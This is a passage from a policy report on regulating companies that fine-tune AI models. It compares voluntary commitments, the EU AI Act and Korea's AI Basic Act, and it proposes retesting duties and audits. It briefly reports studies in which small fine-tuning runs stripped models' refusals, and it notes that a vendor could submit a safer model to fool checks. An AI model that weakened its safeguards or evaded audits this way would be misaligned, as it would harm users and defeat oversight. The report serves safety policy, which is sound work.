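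The scores also cannot show what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. The studies of chemical plants have the same selection problem.

None of the 30 questions is about whether anyone retests a model after customising it. The version of the commitments that the second group signed also applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing one, so a company could fine-tune a smaller model carelessly without violating the commitments.

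### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, AI companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to define how much risk from a model was too much, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it intends to do this.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai. The companies had made this promise in front of the world's press, and it was easy to check, yet about a year and a half later only 60 per cent had kept it. All 20 carmakers that signed the American pledge on automatic braking kept it, though they had more than six years to do so.

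*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scores the twelve frameworks that companies did publish against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the gap between 18 and 54 can't be due to a lack of known methods, because at least one company already uses each of them.

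These scores measure what companies promised, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The request in Japan's Guidelines to "ensure safety" after retraining has the same weakness.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process

When Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to report on how they follow the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes questions based on the code's 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD publishes the answers in full and warns that taking part does not count as complying with any other framework.

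Thirteen companies promised to take part in the OECD's framework for monitoring the G7 Hiroshima AI Code when it launched, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six were American. The OECD had reports from 19 organisations by April 2025, according to its announcement *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Its first review, in September 2025, covered 25.

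The large Japanese share gives some support to Yoshinaga's view that Japanese companies follow their government's lead. But the scheme was Japan's idea, and most of the seven are big companies that routinely deal with ministries.

Companies that build AI into other people's systems can report too. The 13 included NEC, which has built an assistant for an insurer, and Salesforce, which sells business software. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) also lists advisory firms, research bodies and educational institutions as participants. But none of the 13 resembles a vendor with twenty employees, and 25 reports is very few compared with the thousands of downstream developers that Williams and colleagues estimate.

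The OECD released a simpler version of the framework in June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next review (OECD, 2026). Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told IT-Online that the new process would particularly help small and medium-sized companies. It should help those that already want to report, but a vendor whose clients have never heard of the Hiroshima process gains very little by filling in even a short form.

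### Japan's code on AI and intellectual property

In August 2026 the Japanese government adopted a code asking companies to disclose, in outline, what data they train generative AI on and how, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. This is a different kind of soft law, called "comply or explain" and borrowed from corporate governance. A company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so.

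The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* has three principles. A company should publish an outline of its model, its training data and its measures to protect intellectual property. If a writer or artist who is preparing legal action asks whether a particular web address is in the training data, the company should answer. It should also answer users who ask this because something they generated resembles an existing work.

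The code is unusually precise about which customisers it covers:

| Company | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Offers a general-purpose model to the public | Yes |
| Adapts such a model for one client's internal work, using only that client's data | No |
| Is that client, and offers the result to its own customers as a chatbot | No |
| Sells a model specialised for one industry to several companies in it | Yes, but only for what it added |
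| Builds an industry model solely from the data of the companies that will use it | No |
| Only uses AI internally | No |

Most of these exemptions for customised models apply only if the system generates content solely from the client's data. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned model could never qualify, because its answers also draw on what the base model learned. The Tokyo vendor probably falls outside the code anyway, because it supplies only one insurer and the code covers companies that supply the public. It would be covered if it sold the same model to the whole insurance industry. The law firm Miyake similarly warns its clients that a company may come under the code once it sells an industry-specific model to outsiders.

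Holding such a vendor responsible only for what it added works well for training data, because the vendor can list the documents it used and the base developer can answer for the rest. It would work badly for safety, because the vendor's additions can weaken the base developer's safeguards, and both companies could still truthfully report that their own part was fine. A safety code would need the vendor to answer for the whole model it delivers, at least by comparing it with the original.

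#### Why the panel expected foreign companies to ignore it

The government's expert panel on intellectual property discussed the idea in November 2025. The minutes, which don't name the speakers, record many doubts. Several members expected large foreign platforms to ignore the code, or to pretend to comply by publishing an empty explanation, while Japanese companies followed it. One pointed out that a company that defies a corporate governance code may lose investors or even its stock-exchange listing, but would face nothing comparable for defying this code. Another thought American companies were unlikely to take part because American law doesn't require them to disclose this information.

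Members from AI companies worried about competition. They said Japanese developers mostly obey robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors a website accepts. Rivals that ignore it collect more data and can train better models, so obeying it costs money. One member admitted that their company would comply only on the surface if foreign companies did so. The member also complained that companies gain nothing from following the ministries' AI Guidelines and aren't harmed if they don't, and suggested rewarding compliance with extra points in government tenders.

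That remark is surprising in Japan, where companies supposedly follow official guidance out of habit. Other members said their companies would probably comply if asked, but they were describing their own companies in front of officials, and even they wanted some reward for complying.

Some panel members also defended the code. One argued that a list of who had responded would be useful in itself, and that a poor response would be evidence that a law was needed. Some members of the public made a similar case in the 2,161 comments the government received. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, they hoped companies would use the disclosures to vet AI vendors, and wanted work on a law to begin if enough businesses ignored the code.

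A member also warned that the burden would be heavy for start-ups that further train published models (fine-tuning vendors). The government later narrowed the code considerably, and the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's lobby group, welcomed the change.

#### Who signed up

The government began accepting notifications on 26 October 2026. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies submitted notifications on the first day, including Google, SB Intuitions and ABEJA. So at least one large foreign platform responded, contrary to what much of the panel had predicted. But Google said it would not answer rights holders' questions about individual web addresses, and answering those questions is the part of the code most useful to an artist with a complaint.

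ABEJA gave the same answer, so the Japanese and foreign companies behaved alike on this point, although the panel had imagined the Japanese ones as conscientious and the foreign ones as evasive. ABEJA's notification also shows that companies that customise models sometimes join voluntary schemes, though ABEJA's head advises the government on AI law.

Nobody in government checks whether what the companies publish is accurate. According to the official sign-up form, the office confirms only that a company is in business and that its web page contains the required statements. The code has one rule that would be valuable in a safety code. According to the draft of 18 August, a week before adoption, a company that has no system for answering questions can't use that as an excuse not to answer, and must say when it will have one. Under a similar rule for safety tests, a vendor that had never run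 one would have to say when it would.

### The American accord of September 2026

The newest promises are too recent to judge. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

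These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which were often worded so loosely that Wang's team had to invent its own tests. In January anyone will be able to ask each of the six who its auditor is. It will be harder to learn whether the audits are effective, particularly if their terms stay private. Secrecy had already become an issue with an earlier voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems. In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the president to publish that framework and objected to a confidential process.

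### Small customisers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few dozen organisations, most of them large and closely watched. It is a poor guide to the hundreds or more of small companies that customise models, whose record would probably be worse. Journalists and researchers check OpenAI's promises line by line, but nobody does this for a small Tokyo vendor that has made no promises and has no policy staff to draft them.

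Wang's results point the same way. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Size and fame don't fully explain the gap, since Apple and IBM were among the ten. Some of the commitments also suited the ten less well. Still, these companies had made a public promise to the White House, so it would be surprising if unknown vendors did better with guidelines they had never agreed to follow.

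Vendors might respond better to a clear request for a before-and-after test than the large developers' record suggests, especially if the request came from a client who hadn't yet paid. The test takes an afternoon, whereas guarding weights against spies is expensive and a promise to abandon a dangerous model could cost a developer billions. None of these schemes has asked small companies for anything so cheap and specific.

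## Whether binding rules for customisers would do better

Unlike Japan, the European Union and South Korea have AI laws that carry fines, and both laws address companies that modify someone else's model. But neither law would have required the Tokyo vendor in the insurance example to check whether its model still refused harmful requests.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The provider must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

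The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. A modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

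C(modification) > C(original) / 3

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

To see how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below this line, take the common approximation that training needs six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of text:

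C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Fine-tuning barely changes N, so the comparison comes down to the amount of text. Suppose the vendor starts from Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It fine-tunes the model on 50,000 call transcripts of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens. Its share of the original computing is then

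150 million / 15 trillion = 0.00001

or 0.001 per cent, when the line is at 33 per cent. The vendor would need about 1.7 billion transcripts to cross it.

Guo and colleagues damaged the same model with much less training. They used 100 examples, repeated five times, which comes to 250,000 tokens at a generous 500 tokens per example. The computation this takes is 20 million times too little to make them providers, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 6 to 75 per cent. Their milder LoRA run, which still did serious damage, was also far below the threshold. The Nomura Research Institute's project would fall short too, since its estimated 7 × 10²¹ operations are about a fifth of the lower fixed threshold.

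The Commission recognises that few modifiers exceed the threshold today and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. It has a sensible reason to use the amount of computing as its measure, because this is fairly easy to estimate and gives some idea of how much a model may have learned. But a model can lose its safeguards without learning much.

Other parts of the Commission's approach would be more useful to Japan. A modifier that becomes a provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added, which keeps compliance costs down. If the model carries systemic risk, however, all the extra duties apply. The Commission also counts a model as on the market when a supplier copies it onto a customer's machines, or when a company uses it internally in ways that affect people's rights. Japan's outline might not cover a vendor that only supplies the model file.

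The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the EU's AI Office has apparently sent providers more than 30 requests for information. A vendor that falls below the threshold is unlikely to receive one.

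### Changing a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, and these apply regardless of the amount of computing involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

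An assistant that drafts answers for call-centre clerks is probably not high-risk under the Act. The insurer's model might be if it were used to set premiums for life or health insurance, which is on the Act's list. The insurer would then have to manage the system's risks, test it, and agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access it needed. That agreement could easily cover safety scores from before and after fine-tuning. Even then, the insurer might test only whether the premiums were accurate and fair, and not whether the model would help with fraud.

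The EU strengthened Article 25 in 2026. The original provider must now give the new provider adequate documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and let it test the system. But the original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier will surely include that restriction in its terms.

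Nobody can yet say how well these rules work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, and that the AI Office is still preparing guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. Meanwhile, companies have to settle much of this between themselves. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick to who is responsible for a modified model, recommends doing so by contract.

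### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, "developing" AI includes modifying it in a way that significantly affects its performance, so the Tokyo vendor would probably count as a developer if it worked in Seoul. However, a developer has few duties unless its AI is among the world's most powerful or is "high-impact". High-impact AI is used by a company in a field such as healthcare or lending and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. A system generally isn't high-impact if a qualified person properly reviews its output and makes the final decision, which is roughly what the insurer's clerks do.

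The rules for the most powerful models cover those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A company that substantially modifies such a model may become responsible for it. One example of substantial modification in the government's guidelines is apparently retraining a third or more of the model's weights. This has the opposite flaw to the European rule. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples would count, but LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, might not, however much data the company used. Another example, fine-tuning that changes the model's risk profile, fits the problem much better, but a company can't know whether the risk profile has changed without testing the model.

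In August 2026 the software industry's lobby group, BSA (2026), criticised draft rules that would put these duties into practice. If a company's modification brought a model over the threshold, the company would have to assess risks from the model's whole life, including training it had no part in and can't examine. The base developer might have no duty, because its own model was below the threshold. BSA wants the modifier to be responsible only for the risks its changes create. That seems fair, and a before-and-after test measures those risks. BSA also asks the government not to hold base developers automatically responsible for what customisers do, which would suit members such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

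Korea's rules for high-impact systems include a sensible incentive that Japan could copy. A company that uses a developer's AI without materially modifying it can adopt many of the developer's safety measures as its own. A company that does materially modify the AI can't simply rely on those measures, so it has a reason to find out what its changes have done. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least a year, although it can inspect companies and order corrections in the meantime.

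Ten months after the law took effect, Korean experts were still asking whom it covered. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, told a seminar in November that a lender using its own AI in-house could argue that it doesn't "provide" AI and so has no duties. Kang also said it was unclear whether setting insurance premiums counted as high-impact. Chung Jun-hwa, of the parliament's research service, said Korea still had to consider who should be responsible for a model that was sound when its developer supplied it but became defective after further training.

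### The insurance example under each set of rules

| Rules | Must anyone test the fine-tuned model's refusals? | Who would have found the rise from 2 to 12 in 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Guidelines | No, though the general advice on safety could cover it | The vendor, if it already knew about the problem |
| Japan's draft amendment | No, the model is too weak | Nobody |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No, the vendor is far below the one-third line | Nobody |
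| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not for a clerk's assistant | Nobody, but perhaps the insurer if the model set life or health premiums |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably not, while clerks make the decisions | Nobody |

European and Korean lawmakers were mainly concerned with very powerful models and sensitive decisions, and a call-centre assistant involves neither. Bigger fines under the same rules would not affect the vendor, because it wouldn't be breaking those rules. Japan would need a duty that begins when a company changes a model's weights.

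### Regulating customisers or base developers

Williams and colleagues set out the case for and against regulating customisers directly. Direct rules would let a regulator act against a company that had made a model more dangerous, instead of relying on the base developer to do it. Well-meaning companies would know what the law required of them. Even a light duty, such as registration, would give the government some information about who customises models, which Japan's ministries know little about now.

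But binding rules would have to cover thousands of customisers, and rules tend to cost small companies proportionately more. Some companies might leave the market, and others might ignore the law because they expected nobody to enforce it. A customiser may also lack the access or expertise to judge the risks of a model it didn't build. This last objection is strong against a duty to produce a full safety analysis, which requires scarce specialists, but much weaker against a duty to ask two models 100 questions.

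A more fundamental objection to binding rules is that Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm. They suggest this may be because the link to a modification is hard to prove, and advise governments to watch for such cases before regulating customisers. But harm is very hard to trace to fine-tuning unless someone tests the model before and after, so a government that waits for proof of harm before requiring tests could wait for years even if the harm is common.

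They also sketch a narrower duty that could be introduced later. It would apply to companies that modify an already regulated model and have knowingly weakened its safeguards, or have some other reason to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register, and then show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it. This would work against people who remove safeguards on purpose, but it would not cover the Tokyo vendor, whose model is unregulated and who has no idea that anything is wrong. Because the duty depends on what a company knows, it could even discourage testing for accidental damage.

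Williams and colleagues are more confident that governments will need to make base developers address customisation. Governments could require developers to monitor their customers' fine-tuning, vet customers, limit how much customers may change a model, or leave a safety margin for likely changes. Some developers already do part of this, as OpenAI apparently did in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues. If the vendor had used a service like OpenAI's, the base developer might well have found the problem.

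However, the vendor downloaded its model, and most of these measures don't work once someone else has the weights. A developer that was held responsible for everything its customers did might stop releasing weights, or refuse to let Japanese companies use them. Japan would lose a good deal, because so many of its companies start from Qwen or Llama. Williams and colleagues also warn that strict upstream rules could strengthen the largest developers and lead them to keep customers' chat logs for a long time.

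The technology lobby group CCIA (2025) told the Korean government that the company that fine-tunes a model and builds it into a product is often the one that knows how it behaves. CCIA was arguing about who should label AI-made content, and its position would benefit big developers, but its point holds for downloaded models.

A base developer can help even with a model it gives away. Before release, it could fine-tune the model on a few ordinary datasets and publish how much the rate of harmful answers changed, which would warn the vendor about the problem. If it also published the test questions and the original model's scores, the vendor would only need to run the same questions on its customised version and compare the results.

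### Five intermediate designs

Japan could adopt something between its present guidelines and a full licensing system. The table shows how well five possibilities satisfy the four conditions that such a system must meet.

| Design | Clear instruction | Detection | Deterrence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Doesn't tell anyone to test | Slow, and only if someone notices harm | Some, if hiding an incident brings a fine | Any company the law names |
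| Duty to retest and pass on the scores | Yes | Good, if the scores are honest | The client can see that a score is missing | All vendors in principle |
| Reduced liability for those who test | Yes, if the law specifies the test | Good among companies that take part | Weak where the risk of being sued is low | Companies that worry about lawsuits |
| Testing as a condition of public contracts | Yes | Good, if the scores are honest | Strong, since the vendor loses the sale | Government suppliers only |
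| Random checks by J-AISI | Only alongside another rule | Good, and can reveal false scores | Depends on how often it checks and on the penalty | Vendors it can find |

#### Incident reports

Korea's draft rules would give the developer of a very powerful model 24 hours to report a safety incident. The developer would then have seven days to describe its first response and 15 to explain the cause and the remedy. BSA warns that a vague definition of an incident could lead companies to assess fewer risks so they have fewer incidents to report. It would prefer to count only specific harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would exclude trivial mistakes, but also most of the harm the insurer's assistant is likely to cause. A false injury claim for a few hundred thousand yen would not count, and nobody would report a dozen of them as a pattern.

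#### A duty to retest

A duty to retest would address the problem most directly. Any company that changed a model's weights and supplied the result to someone else would have to test the old and new versions on the same harmful requests and give the client both scores. It would also have to report how often each version refused harmless requests. If the law let J-AISI choose the requests, parliament wouldn't have to amend it whenever testing methods improved.

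The law probably shouldn't set a pass mark, because graders disagree too much and the tolerable rate depends on what the model is for. Requiring the vendor to disclose the scores would be enough. The insurer's staff don't need to understand language models to notice that a score has risen from 2 to 12, or that the scores are missing from the contract. An insurer that ignored the figures would find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

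The ministries could start by recommending the same test in the Guidelines. Williams and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance lets a government try out a requirement before imposing it. After a year of voluntary testing, the ministries would know what the test costs, how often ordinary fine-tuning does damage, and which vendors ignore the recommendation.

#### Reduced liability

A partial shield from lawsuits could reward vendors for testing. It should protect only vendors that disclosed the scores and dealt with any serious decline. Otherwise, a vendor could get the 12 in 100 result, ship the model anyway and still be shielded from lawsuits by people the model harmed.

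This design offers fine-tuning vendors little, because it reduces a risk of having to pay damages that is already small. Williams and colleagues mention an alternative, a legal presumption of responsibility. If a court presumed that a vendor without test results had caused the harm, unless the vendor could prove otherwise, skipping the test would carry a serious risk of having to pay damages.

#### Public contracts

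The government could demand scores from its own suppliers without a new law, by having the Digital Agency add them to its procurement checklist. Korea is already using procurement to steer its AI industry. In May 2026 the law firm Shin & Kim described a planned scheme under which officials confirm which AI products public buyers should consider first. A Korean bill reported by 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, would go further by requiring a security review before public bodies use AI.

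#### Random checks

Someone has to check whether the scores are true, and J-AISI is the obvious candidate. Suppose 500 vendors have registered and it checks 50 of them a year. Each vendor then has a 10 per cent chance of being checked in any year and a 27 per cent chance over three years (1 − 0.9³). If skipping a test saves ¥200,000, a penalty of more than ¥2 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. If each check took four working days, including correspondence, the programme would need about one full-time employee.

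J-AISI would need new powers for this, a list of vendors, and test questions that vendors had not seen. It would also have to test the model the client was actually running, since a dishonest vendor could submit a safer one. Insurers might object to outsiders using a model trained on their customers' calls. J-AISI could reduce the risk of exposing customers' data by running the test on the insurer's own machines and taking away only the answers.

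### The burden on small companies

Suppose a vendor retrains models for ten clients every month, and each test takes half a day of staff time, mostly to read the answers that the grading program has flagged. That makes 120 tests and 60 working days a year. For a vendor with twenty employees who each work 240 days a year, this is 1.25 per cent of its labour. For a two-person firm with the same clients, it is 12.5 per cent, which could decide whether the business survives.

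The government could lower the cost of testing without exempting anyone. J-AISI's free tool can already run the questions automatically. A vendor could have a person read the flagged answers for the first version of a model, and after that only when the score changes by more than a few points. Williams and colleagues list the number of employees as one criterion a government might use to narrow its rules, but exempting small companies would release many of the vendors that most need the instruction. Exempting uses where little can go wrong would make more sense.

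### Foreign vendors

Japan's insurers can also hire a vendor in Singapore or California, so a rule that bound only domestic companies would put vendors in Tokyo at a disadvantage. The EU requires many foreign model providers to appoint a representative in Europe. Korea has a similar rule, but according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, it generally applies only to companies that meet one of three thresholds: worldwide revenue of about $662 million, AI revenue of $6.6 million or a million daily users in Korea. A small foreign vendor would be well below all three.

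Another method is to put the duty on whoever brings the model into the country. When a developer has clearly excluded the European market but another company builds the model into a product there, the Commission treats that company as the provider. Japan could require an insurer to get both scores from its vendor, wherever the vendor was, or run the test itself. Officials can always find the insurer, and a large one could afford the work. A language school with a foreign chatbot would struggle, and would probably have to choose a vendor that supplied the scores. The method also fails when a foreign company sells a customised model directly to Japanese consumers, because no Japanese business is there to take on the duty.
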